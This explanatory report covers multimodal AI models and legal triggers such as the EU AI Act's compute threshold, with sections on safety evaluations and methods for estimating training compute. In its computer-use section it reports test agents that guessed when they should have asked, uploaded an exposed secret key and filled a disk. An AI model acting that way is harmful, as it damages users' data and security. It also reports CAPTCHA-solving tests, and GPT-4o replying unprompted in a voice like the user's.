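# Multimodal AI models and the thresholds that trigger extra legal obligations

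## What multimodal models are and what a regulatory trigger does

A multimodal AI model takes in or produces more than one type of data, or modality, such as text, images, audio, video or biological sequences. Many of the best-known AI models began as language models, which handle only text, and their developers later added images and sound. In the same years, governments began to attach extra obligations to a small group of powerful models, such as monitoring a model after release and reporting serious incidents. A trigger is the test in a law or policy that determines whether such obligations apply to a particular model or developer.

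*The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) recounts how the European Union first built its AI Act around the uses of AI systems. ChatGPT appeared while lawmakers were still working on the Act, and they added a parallel set of rules for general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. By the time the Act entered into force in August 2024, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had already moved from GPT-4, which could process images, to GPT-4o, which could also generate speech and images.

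### How one network handles several types of data

A language model calculates with numbers, so it first has to convert text into numbers. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. A vector is a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The network processes the whole sequence of vectors together, so that the calculation for each token can draw on the tokens around it, and then calculates a probability for each possible next token. The network can process vectors made from other kinds of data in the same way.

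An encoder converts other kinds of data into vectors. For images, a common design cuts the picture into small squares and passes them through a separate network, which returns one vector per square. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into squares of 16 by 16, yields 14 × 14 = 196 vectors. These may differ in length from the language model's vectors, so a further layer converts them. In the simplest case, this layer multiplies each encoder vector *u* by a matrix *W*, learned in training, to give a vector *v* = *Wu* of the right length. The image vectors then join the vectors for the user's words in one sequence, so the model processes a photograph of a broken grill and the question "why won't this start?" together.

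Models process sound in much the same way, using short slices of a recording instead of squares. A model can read video as a series of still images. Google DeepMind's open model Gemma 4 31B does this, according to NVIDIA's *gemma-4-31b-it*.

Developers can train a language model on text first, then attach an encoder and train further to fit the two together. They can also train on mixed data from an early stage, and companies that do this often call the result natively multimodal. A user cannot tell from the product which method the developer used. For GPT-4, OpenAI's *GPTV System Card* describes pre-training, completed in 2022, on a large dataset of both text and images.

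A language model needs extra components to produce images or sound. In one design, the network that writes text also predicts tokens that represent fragments of sound or image, and a decoder turns these into a recording or a picture. In the other, the language model writes a description and passes it to a separately trained generator. Image generators usually use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until a picture that fits the description remains. Latent diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture to save computation, and Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* calls it the de facto standard for modern image and video models.

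### When images and voice reached users

OpenAI released GPT-4 to paying ChatGPT subscribers on 14 March 2023, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. In its launch post, OpenAI called GPT-4 a large multimodal model, though only its input was multimodal, since it accepted text and images but produced only text. IEEE Spectrum contrasted it with DALL-E and Stable Diffusion, two earlier systems that generated images from text. The public could not yet use GPT-4's image input. OpenAI began with a single partner, the Danish startup Be My Eyes, which connects blind and low-vision people with volunteers. OpenAI's *Be My Eyes* describes how the startup began work on an automated volunteer that could explain what a photograph showed.

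OpenAI's *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023) announced image input and voice, which reached paying users in the two weeks from 25 September 2023. GPT-4 processed images itself, but voice required two other models. Whisper, a speech recognition system, turned the user's words into text, the language model answered in text, and another model read the answer aloud. Image output also relied on a separate model, DALL·E 3, which OpenAI connected to ChatGPT on 16 October 2023.

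The chain of three voice models was slow and lost information. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) reports an average delay of 5.4 seconds with GPT-4, which could not observe a speaker's tone or background noise and could not laugh or sing in reply. GPT-4o, which OpenAI announced on 13 May 2024, replaced the chain with a single network trained on text, vision and audio together. It accepted any combination of text, audio, images and video, produced any combination of text, audio and images, and answered speech in 320 milliseconds on average.

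Users received these abilities in stages. On the day of the announcement, they could send GPT-4o text and images and get text back. A test version of its voice mode followed on 30 July 2024, and all Plus and Team subscribers began to receive voice mode in the week of 24 September, except in the European Union, the United Kingdom and a few other European countries, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of Advanced Voice to All Plus and Team Subscribers* reported. Image output became available on 25 March 2025, more than ten months after OpenAI had first described the model as able to produce images. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) announced GPT-4o as the default image generator for free and paying users, replacing DALL·E.

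A product can have more or fewer modalities than the model behind it. In late 2023, ChatGPT could generate images even though GPT-4 could not. According to OpenAI, GPT-4o could generate images for most of the following year, but ordinary users had no access to that ability. A law that bases a duty on modality has to specify whether it means the product's modalities or the model's, and whether the relevant date is the end of training or the day of release.

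Leading models today accept text and images, and some also accept audio and video. They mostly write text, while companion models produce speech, pictures and video. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the specification of the flagship model it released in September 2026, lists text and image input, text output, and no support for audio or video. The model can call on an image generator as a tool, and ChatGPT's voice feature now runs on a separate family, GPT-Live. OpenAI calls Astra its most capable model, yet it supports fewer modalities than GPT-4o did in 2024, so the number of modalities is a poor measure of capability, at least across OpenAI's own models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes a model that reads text, images, audio and video and writes text, while its *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes one that takes the same four inputs and creates video.

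### What a trigger is for

No regulator has the staff to examine every model, and most models do not warrant it. Regulators in other fields usually solve the same problem by picking a measurable sign of risk and attaching duties to it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the governor of California requested, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which whoever exceeds a set value for a quantity of interest receives more scrutiny.

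One of their examples comes from banking. The risk is that one bank's failure might damage the whole financial system. Nobody can measure that risk directly, so American law uses a proxy, or measurable stand-in, which is the bank's total assets. The threshold value is $250 billion, and banks above it have a duty to submit to closer supervision by the Federal Reserve. The AI Act's best-known trigger has the same four parts. The risk is large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The proxy is training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual steps of arithmetic, used to train the model. The threshold value is 10²⁵ FLOP, and the duties include the monitoring and incident reports mentioned above.

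Critics of a trigger may object to its threshold or to the metric itself. Some accept training compute as a proxy but think 10²⁵ is too low, while others think no threshold would work because compute is too weak an indicator of danger. Meyers and colleagues lean towards the second view and doubt that training compute is a sufficient, or even a necessary, criterion for estimating a model's risk. (Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that supported their project, though the paper disclaims any influence on its views.) Bommasani and colleagues want lawmakers to be able to replace the metric as well as update the threshold.

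The triggers that lawmakers have used or proposed for AI fall into five families:

- **Compute:** the total arithmetic that went into training the model.
- **Measured capability:** the model's results in tests, for instance at finding weaknesses in software.
- **Developer size:** the staff, revenue or spending of the company that makes the model.
- **Reach:** the number of people who directly interact with the model.
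- **Data type:** the modalities that the model learns from, reads or produces.

Bommasani and colleagues sort possible thresholds into four groups, based on properties of the developer, the cost, the model and the impact. None of their example thresholds is based on data type, although they list modality among the ways in which models differ and compare Meta's Llama 3.3, which reads and writes only text, with Google's Gemini 2.0, which handles several kinds of input and output. The AI Act does include modality among the criteria for placing a model in its stricter tier.

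A proxy also has to be practical, and Bommasani and colleagues propose three considerations. The first is when the number becomes known. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but it learns the test results only once the model exists and the number of users only after release. A rule about handling training data cannot sensibly depend on a number known only after training. The second is measurability, because disagreement over how to measure something will stall a rule that relies on it. The third is whether outsiders can check the number. They point to an earlier AI policy in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and as a result hardly any complied.

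Modality does well on these practical points. Developers normally decide before training which types of data a model will handle, and little calculation is needed. Anyone with access to a released product can see what it accepts and produces, except for abilities the developer has built but held back, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's image output. It is harder to determine whether modality indicates anything about risk.

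### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

Any proxy for risk will misclassify some cases. The law measures a quantity *x* and imposes duties when *x* reaches a threshold *t*. If lawmakers could see the true risk *r*, they would instead impose the duties when *r* reaches some level *r*\*. The law is over-inclusive when it burdens a low-risk case (*x* ≥ *t* but *r* < *r*\*) and under-inclusive when it exempts a high-risk one (*x* < *t* but *r* ≥ *r*\*).

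A law covering every AI developer with at least 1,000 employees would apply to a supermarket chain with 50,000 staff that had trained a small model to sort customer complaints, but not to a 200-person laboratory with one of the most capable models in the world. Bommasani and colleagues warn against general measures of company size for this reason. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer of influential models, and note that even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by a conventional measure such as headcount.

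Changing the threshold does not fix the rule. A threshold of 100 employees would cover the laboratory, but also many ordinary businesses that experiment with AI. A threshold of 100,000 would exempt both the supermarket and the laboratory. When a proxy tracks risk closely, lawmakers can reduce one kind of error without adding much of the other. Here, employee count has little to do with risk, so any choice of *t* leads to many errors.

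Multimodal models test the existing proxies by raising two questions: should a new modality change a model's legal tier, and would adding one carry the model across any threshold lawmakers have set? Suppose a developer trains a text model to hold spoken conversations. The model's compute total rises by the amount used in the extra training, which may be small or large. Its test results reflect the change only if the testers speak to it or use tasks that depend on sound. The company's headcount stays roughly the same, and the number of users may grow, but only after release. A trigger based on data type would apply as soon as voice was added, whether it made the model more dangerous or just more pleasant to use. OpenAI had to judge that difference for GPT-4o and concluded from its own tests that voice did not meaningfully increase the severe risks it tracks.

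## What image, audio and video abilities add to a model's risks

A new modality can change a model's risks in two ways. It can add an ability that a text model lacks, such as recognising a person from a photograph. It can also give people another way to use an ability the model already has, as when a student photographs a chemistry question instead of typing it. Only the first gives lawmakers a reason to treat modality itself as a sign of danger, because the student could have typed the question and got the same answer.

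Testers can tell the two apart by running the same model with and without the new input. For images, the contribution is the model's score on a set of questions with the accompanying pictures minus its score with text alone. The result depends on what replaces the pictures. If testers simply remove a photograph, the model has to guess at questions about it, so a large difference shows little except that the questions needed the photograph. If an expert describes the photograph in words, the difference shows how much the model gains by processing the picture directly. Developers rarely publish either comparison, so most of the evidence on modality is indirect.

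### Faces, places and voices

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes the company's tests and safeguards for GPT-4's image input. OpenAI tested whether the model could name people in photographs, using public collections of pictures of celebrities and members of Congress, and pictures of its own employees to represent less public people. After safety training, the model refused more than 98% of these requests, and its accuracy fell to 0%. The ability to recognise faces came with image input, and these figures measure the safeguards OpenAI had to add to keep the model from using it.

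Blind people who tested the Be My Eyes app asked to know what the people around them looked like, which sighted people learn at a glance, so OpenAI designed features that would describe faces without naming anyone. The model could also work out where a photo was taken, though usually only down to the city. OpenAI judged that this limit reduced the chance of finding someone's exact location with the model alone.

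Speech brought similar problems. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that an early version of the model correctly refused to identify a speaker from the sound of their voice in 83% of test cases, and the released version in 98%. The company still wanted the model to answer when the words themselves identified the speaker, as with a famous line by Abraham Lincoln, and the released version did so 83% of the time. OpenAI also trained the model to hedge about traits that a voice can reveal, such as an accent, and to refuse to guess those it cannot, such as intelligence. Correct behaviour on these questions rose from 60% to 84%.

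GPT-4o could also imitate voices. In rare cases during testing, it replied in a voice like the user's own without being asked. OpenAI limited the product to a few preset voices made with actors, and added a separate program that checks the output and cuts it off if the voice changes. In OpenAI's own tests, this program detected every meaningful deviation. Some early testers spoke to GPT-4o as if they had formed a bond with it, and one said "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought that speech might strengthen such attachments but had not measured the effect.

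These abilities clearly depend on modality. A model that cannot process sound cannot recognise a voice, and a written description of a stranger's face is a poor substitute for the face. But they do not require a general-purpose model. OpenAI noted that the risks of voice imitation in GPT-4o closely resembled those of Voice Engine, its specialised speech generator. A small system that only copies voices could help a fraudster as much as a frontier model (one at or near the most capable level of its time). Some laws therefore regulate synthetic media and emotion recognition directly, whatever the size of the model.

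### Early tests of severe risks

The AI Act's stricter tier mainly concerns larger harms, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI stated in a footnote that GPT-4's image input did not meaningfully alter the model's capabilities in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, or in other areas such as self-replication, and it carried over its earlier assessment of GPT-4. It offered this as a judgement and did not report tests with and without images.

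The judgement was plausible at the time because the model read scientific images poorly. Outside experts looking for failures on OpenAI's behalf found that it could extract complex information from diagrams in research papers, but it sometimes merged two adjacent labels, overlooked mathematical symbols, and misidentified fentanyl and cocaine from drawings of their chemical structures. These errors made it an unreliable guide to dangerous chemistry, but the judgement might not hold for later models with better vision. By August 2024, OpenAI had found that GPT-4o could sometimes identify a protein family from a picture of its structure or interpret contamination in a bacterial culture, though it still made frequent errors with multi-panel figures.

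GPT-4o's system card offers more measurements, but few of them involve sound. OpenAI tested the model in four categories of severe risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and autonomous action. It used audio only in the persuasion tests. Its finding that voice did not raise these risks therefore rests on a direct test for persuasion and on reasoning for the other three. The reasoning is sensible enough, because a question about computer code contains the same information whether the user speaks or types it. METR, an organisation that measures how well models work on their own, gave GPT-4o 86 tasks and found no significant improvement over GPT-4. Training on sound and images therefore had not visibly made the model better at autonomous work, although the two models differed in many other ways.

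OpenAI rated the persuasion risk of text as marginally medium and that of voice as low, contrary to the common expectation that a human-sounding voice would be more dangerous. The voice study included more than 3,800 people in American states without a close Senate race. AI audio clips shifted their opinions 78% as much as clips recorded by a human did, and conversations with the AI shifted them 65% as much as conversations with a person. A week later, the measured effects were close to zero. However, the text study used different political questions and compared the model with professional article writers, so the two ratings do not show what voice adds to the same argument. To measure that, the researchers would have had to give some participants a script to read and others the same script to hear.

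A model's safeguards have to cover every type of input it accepts. OpenAI compared how well its safeguards worked with text and with audio by taking the written requests it used to test for harmful answers and converting them to speech with a text-to-speech program. The model avoided unsafe answers in 95% of cases with text and 93% with audio. It avoided refusing harmless requests in 81% of cases with text and 82% with audio. Because only the modality changed, the result is good evidence that most of the safety training carried over to audio. However, the synthetic recordings lacked the background noise, cross-talk and varied intonation of ordinary conversation.

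### Laboratory images and the Virology Capabilities Test

Image input could matter most for severe risks in biology, where researchers have to judge experimental results by eye. A virologist may look at the shape of infected cells under a microscope or the pattern of bands on a gel. Much of this skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and seldom write down. Biosecurity researchers have long thought that the need for tacit knowledge stops someone with only a textbook from making a dangerous virus. They worry that a model able to interpret a failed experiment could lower that barrier.

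Götting and colleagues introduced the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025 to measure such knowledge. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that runs the test on new models, describes 322 questions on the fundamental, tacit and visual knowledge involved in isolating viruses, modifying them genetically, growing tissue cultures and finding out why experiments fail. The questions focus on methods with both legitimate and harmful uses, and leave out overtly hazardous material. According to TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks results on such tests, the knowledge had to be important for competent laboratory work and hard to find with a web search, and other experts reviewed the questions. A typical question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

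The scoring is strict. Each question comes with between four and ten statements, and the model must select all the true ones and none of the false ones. If *S*ᵢ is the correct set of statements for question *i* and *Ŝ*ᵢ is the set the model selects, its accuracy over *N* questions is

accuracy = (1/*N*) Σᵢ **1**[*Ŝ*ᵢ = *S*ᵢ],

where **1**[…] equals 1 if the two sets match exactly and 0 otherwise. Guessing achieves very little. Four statements allow 15 possible selections, if at least one statement is true, and ten allow 1,023. This is one reason why a score of around 50% is more impressive here than in an ordinary multiple-choice exam.

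Models have outscored the human experts on this test. SecureBio examined GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026, and the later of the two versions it received scored 52.0% on the full set, with images. That was higher than the score of every virologist who had taken the test, though the experts often answered only a subset of the questions. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had previously outscored them all. TakeoverBench lists 48% for Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for OpenAI's next model.

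None of these scores measures how much the images contributed. A newer version of the test, from July 2026, gives a partial answer because 172 of its 279 questions require images and the other 107 use only text, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The American company ran Beam, the open-weight model introduced in the report, and twelve other open models on the text questions alone. Beam scored 52%, and the best model, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%. Human experts scored 21.1% on the same questions.

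So a model can outperform virologists by a wide margin on practical virology without image input. These figures are not comparable with the scores for the full test, because the questions and the version differ. The 52% for Beam and the 52.0% for GPT-5.5 match only by coincidence. But the results on the text questions alone show that much of the knowledge the test measures does not depend on image input.

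The remaining 172 questions make up 62% of the newer test, and a text-only model cannot fairly attempt them. If such a model got 52% of the text questions right and all of the image questions wrong, its score on the whole test would be 0.52 × 107 ÷ 279, or about 20%. Adding image input could then more than double its score without teaching it any new virology. The danger might not rise as much, because a user in a real laboratory can describe a photograph to a text model. An experienced virologist would do this well and gain little from image input. A beginner may not know which shapes in the photograph matter, so being able to upload it should help beginners most. This is plausible, but the published scores cannot confirm it. An experiment could test it by giving one model the image questions twice, first with the pictures and then with an expert's written description of each.

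Results on other tests also suggest that knowledge matters more than vision. Of the four question sets that SecureBio used on GPT-5.5, only the virology test contained images. Another of the four, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, follows the virology test's design but covers influenza viruses, coronaviruses and poxviruses that experts consider especially worrying. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% on it, again above every expert who took it. On a similar text-only test of molecular biology, it scored 56.2% and also beat every expert.

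These are all written tests, so a high score does not prove that a model could guide a person through the physical work. Reflection AI says this about the virology test and adds that its own results do not represent performance on the complete, multimodal version.

Developers differ in how much they use the images. Reflection AI left them out and treated the text result as one piece of evidence in its assessment of biological risk. Anthropic's *System card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) lists a multimodal virology test alongside written virology tasks and questions about biological weapons. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached a capability level that requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI let SecureBio run the full test, with images, on GPT-5.5 before release. A regulator who reads "Virology Capabilities Test" in a company's documents has to check which questions the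 company used, because a text-only score could miss part of what a model with image input can do.

### Operating a computer from its screen

Image input has changed what models can do in offices more visibly than in laboratories. Most software has buttons and menus for people, and a program that cannot see the screen can use it only if the developer has provided another interface, such as a command line. A model that reads images receives a screenshot and the user's instruction, then produces an action, such as a click at a particular position or a line of typed text. Another program carries out the action and takes a new screenshot. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or reaches its step limit.

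In 2023, OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 could solve CAPTCHAs, the visual puzzles that websites use to keep automated programs out, and warned that this ability would let AI systems interact with services designed for humans.

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) is a demanding test of this kind of work, with 108 tasks that would take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent (a model that acts through software on a user's behalf) must file a travel expense claim. It reads the company's instructions, finds the right amounts among receipts, emails and bank records, looks up employee details in an earlier report, and enters everything into an old-fashioned web portal. A new email may change the task partway through, and the agent may have to ask the user about an inconsistency.

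The researchers check each task at 27 points on average and report two scores. The partial score gives credit for each point the agent reaches. The full-completion score counts a task only if the agent gets everything right. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best results of the models they tested in June 2026, with 20.6% of the tasks completed in full and a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% in full and had a partial score of 49.5%. Because the two scores differ so much for the same run, comparisons between models are meaningful only if they use the same score.

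Poor vision does not seem to explain most of the failures. Leading agents completed about 80% of the tasks in the original OSWorld, which took people a median of roughly two minutes. In the longer tasks, they could usually find and press the right button. They failed because they forgot a condition in the instructions, missed information that arrived midway, guessed when they should have asked the user, or didn't check their work. None of the models in the researchers' comparison by task length completed any task that takes people more than 163 minutes.

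Agents also do much of their work without clicking or typing in programs' windows. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on writing code, handling files or calling other software directly, while Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on these methods and the same share on clicking and typing in windows. Another project, *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), gives its agent both a command line and control of the screen for the same tasks. An agent without vision could presumably do some of this work, but all the models in the OSWorld 2.0 experiments received screenshots, so the results do not show how much. To measure how much vision contributes, the researchers would have to repeat the tasks with a text description of the screen or with only the command line.

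Agents can do damage even when the user isn't malicious. One uploaded a project to a code-sharing site and exposed a secret access key that someone had left in a file. Another detected that the computer had about 398 megabytes of free space but downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, which filled the disk. Image input lets agents use many more programs, which gives them more places to make such mistakes, although neither of these accidents was caused by a failure of vision.

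Newer models have appeared since these tests, so the June figures probably understate what the best agents can now do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists computer use among its improvements over Opus 4.8. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can operate professional software to inspect scientific data and help researchers decide what to study next.

### Video generators and tasks nobody trained them for

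The models discussed so far take in images and produce text or actions. Learning to generate video might itself give a model general abilities, much as learning to predict text also made language models able to translate and write code. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* that something similar has begun to happen with video. The researchers are from Google DeepMind, which also developed Veo 3, the video generator they studied.

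Google DeepMind researchers gave Veo 3 a starting image and a written instruction, and it produced an eight-second video. To solve a maze, for example, the video had to show a red circle moving to a green circle without crossing a wall. The researchers tried 62 tasks, generally with twelve videos for each, and judged for themselves whether each video had succeeded. They measured seven further tasks more systematically, and analysed 18,384 videos in all. Veo 3 could often outline the objects in a picture, remove a background, or show what would happen to things that float or burn, although Google DeepMind had not trained it specifically for these tasks.

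Veo 3 solved 78% of five-by-five mazes at least once in ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had announced about half a year earlier. The improvement is large, but a model can score this well and still often fail on the first attempt. If a model had a one-in-seven chance of solving a maze on each independent attempt, it would have about a 79% chance of solving it at least once in ten (1 − (6/7)¹⁰).

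Wiedemer and colleagues also report that specialised programs still did better at standard jobs such as finding the edges of objects, where Veo 3 scored 0.77 and the best dedicated system 0.90. When the task was to complete a symmetrical pattern, the best and worst wordings of the instruction produced success rates 40 to 64 percentage points apart. Google's service also uses a language model to rewrite each instruction before the video generator receives it. For some tasks, including simple Sudoku puzzles, the researchers thought that the solution probably came from the language model. To check whether this was also true for mazes, symmetry and robot navigation, they gave the starting images to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong language model, which could not reliably solve those tasks.

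The maze experiment also includes a rare comparison of one model across two modalities. Gemini 2.5 Pro received mazes both as images and as text characters. It generally struggled with the images, but with text it did better than Veo 3 on small mazes. Veo 3 did better on nine-by-nine mazes. Gemini therefore handled the same problem worse as an image than as text, while generating a video seemed to help with larger mazes.

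None of the tasks was dangerous, and the study gives no reason to think that Veo 3 could help with a weapon or a cyberattack. The study matters for regulation because most tests of severe risks use written questions and answers. If video generators developed general problem-solving skills, these tests would not detect them.

### Which risks depend on modality

Image, audio and video abilities most clearly add risk when they let a model recognise faces and voices, work out where a photograph was taken, or imitate speakers. These abilities come from handling images, audio or video, and a specialised system can have them even if it is useless for anything else. The resulting harms are mostly invasions of privacy and fraud. A rule that placed models in a catastrophic-risk tier because they handle these media would impose the wrong duties for such harms and miss the small systems that can cause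 them.

A model's expert knowledge of biology depends mainly on its general ability. Models beat virologists on questions without pictures, and a model can acquire that knowledge from text. The same is probably true of writing malicious code, which is also text, although the tests of GPT-4o in this area did not compare modalities.

Laboratory troubleshooting and computer use fall between the two because they require both accurate perception and good planning. Suppose an agent reads its screens correctly with probability *s* and plans its work correctly with probability *g*, and the two are independent. It will then complete about *s* × *g* of its tasks. While *s* is close to zero, better planning barely helps, so the first usable version of image input can suddenly expand what the agent can do. Once *s* is high, further progress has to come mostly from better planning. The gap between short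 and long tasks in OSWorld suggests that leading models have reached this point with ordinary office software, but they may still be limited by how well they read laboratory images.

A developer that adds image input to a capable text model should therefore repeat its biology and computer-use tests, even if the addition barely increases the model's knowledge. If the developer adds a voice to the same model, it should test for impersonation and speaker identification, but the evidence so far gives much less reason to expect the model's severe risks to change.

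## How training compute is counted when a model handles several modalities

Whether training on images, audio and video puts a model over the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP depends on what the developer counts as training compute and how it estimates the total.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate training compute. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) proposes more detailed rules. It was written for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, but does not represent the Commission's position.

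### Counting from parameters and tokens

The parameter method starts from the model's design. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network, and training sets their values. For each token, the network first makes a forward pass, which produces a prediction. A backward pass then works out how to adjust the parameters to reduce the error. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four. The total is therefore

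*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *P* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. It comes to 6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²), or about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

*D* includes every repetition of the training data. Another model in the guidelines was trained 164 times on the same 61 billion tokens, so its *D* is about 10 trillion. A developer that shows a model the same photographs five times has to count them five times.

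The formula is an approximation for large language models that use every parameter to process every token. For models that activate only part of the network for each token, *P* is the number of active parameters. The formula leaves out the computation that relates the tokens in a sequence to one another, which grows with the length of the sequence. This omission is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation. However, only about 5% of that model's training used very long texts. Long videos can produce very long sequences, so the error could be larger for a model trained on many long videos.

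Some image networks need a different calculation. Convolutional networks, for instance, apply the same parameters repeatedly across an image, so the compute depends on the image's size as well as the number of parameters. The only image generator among the Commission's examples is a diffusion model, and the Commission calculated its training compute from the hardware used.

### Counting from chips and hours

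The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*.

*N* is the number of chips, *L* the training time in seconds, *H* the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and *U* the share of that speed the chips achieve on average. One of the Commission's language models took 370,000 chip-hours on NVIDIA's H100, whose peak speed is 989 trillion FLOP per second. At 50% utilisation, this gives 370,000 × 3,600 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.5, or about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP, compared with 6.5 × 10²³ in the guidelines. The image generator took 200,000 chip-hours on older A100 chips, or about 10²³ FLOP.

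The Commission assumed 50% utilisation in both cases. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. If the H100 chips had achieved 40%, the total would have been 5.3 × 10²³, so a developer near a threshold needs to measure utilisation. It also needs to use the right peak speed, because chips typically run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision.

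Counting chip-hours is convenient for multimodal models because the total covers the encoder, the language model and the image decoder, so the developer doesn't need a separate formula for each. But the developer can't tell from the total how much of the compute went to work the rules exclude, especially if that work ran on the same chips at the same time.

Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation but want developers to report both estimates. For 23 models with enough published information, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommend averaging the two, but in the main text of their study they recommend the geometric mean and in the annex the harmonic mean, which is slightly lower. The choice could matter near the 10²⁵ threshold. If the two estimates were 8.5 × 10²⁴ and 11.9 × 10²⁴, the geometric mean would be 10.06 × 10²⁴, above the threshold,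 and the harmonic mean would be 9.92 × 10²⁴, below it.

The European Commission requires only one estimate of training compute, and the developer can use any method. The developer must document its assumptions, and the estimate must, in its best judgement, be within 30% of the true figure.

### Adding images, audio and video to a text model

Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion text tokens. The parameter method gives

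6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is below the EU threshold. The developer then trains the whole model on another 9 trillion tokens made from images, audio and video. They add

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (9 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The new total is 1.008 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. Adding 9 trillion text tokens instead would have had the same effect, because the formula does not distinguish between modalities.

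However, the number of tokens depends on the encoder. If it turns each picture into 196 tokens, 9 trillion tokens correspond to about 46 billion pictures. An encoder that merged every four of those tokens into one would turn the same pictures into 2.25 trillion tokens, and total training compute would fall to about 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The lower figure is correct because the language model does less arithmetic. As a result, a model's compute can't be worked out from the number of images or hours of video in its training data alone.

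The encoder itself usually adds little compute. Training an encoder with one billion parameters on 9 trillion image tokens would take about 5.4 × 10²² FLOP, roughly half a percent of the total.

Freezing the language model makes a bigger difference. Developers often keep its parameters fixed while they train the encoder and the layer that connects the two. The error signal still passes back through the frozen parameters, but the training program does not calculate adjustments for them. Erben and colleagues therefore count four operations per frozen parameter per token instead of six. In the example, the 9 trillion tokens would add about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, plus a little for the encoder, for a total near 8.8 × 10²⁴. Two developers using the same data and architecture could therefore fall on different sides of the threshold, depending on whether they freeze the language model.

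The original total of 1.008 × 10²⁵ is less than 1% above the threshold of 10²⁵. The Commission tolerates errors of up to 30%, so another good-faith estimate of the same training could easily fall below the threshold. Developers that notify the Commission report compute to two significant figures, so this developer would report 1.0 × 10²⁵, which equals the threshold.

A developer that releases a text model and adds speech a year later has to add the compute used for the new training to the original total. The European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, even after release.

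### When another company adds the modality

Suppose the original developer publishes the text model, and a second company downloads it and trains it on the 9 trillion image, audio and video tokens. The AI Act makes the provider responsible for the resulting model, and defines the provider as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. The guidelines normally treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original model.

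In the example, the second company has used 3.78 ÷ 6.3, or 60%, of the original training compute. When both companies train all the parameters, 6 and *P* cancel out, so the ratio of compute equals the ratio of tokens. The second company would reach the threshold at 5 trillion tokens, one third of the original 15 trillion. Freezing the language model would reduce the company's share to about 40%, still above one third.

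Exceeding the one-third threshold only indicates that a modification has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Compute is a rough guide to such changes, because adding voice with fairly little compute could matter more to users than a long run of extra text training. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission says it expects most fine-tuning to stay below the threshold. A company that crosses it generally has to document only its own changes and training data.

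The second company may also have made a model that belongs in the stricter tier. The guidelines discuss changes to models already in that tier, but do not work through the case of an original model below 10²⁵ FLOP. However, they require a developer that starts from existing parameters to include the compute used to train them. On that reading, the second company's model counts as 1.008 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although the company did only 37.5% of the computation. The original developer's model stays at 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

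A company that modifies a model may be unable to find out or estimate the compute used to train the original, for instance because the developer keeps it secret. If the original is outside the stricter tier, the guidelines then set the limit at a third of 10²³ FLOP, the level they use to identify general-purpose models. A model with 70 billion parameters reaches that limit, 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, after about 79 billion tokens of further training instead of 5 trillion. If the original is in the stricter tier, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP.

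### Encoders, generators and merged models

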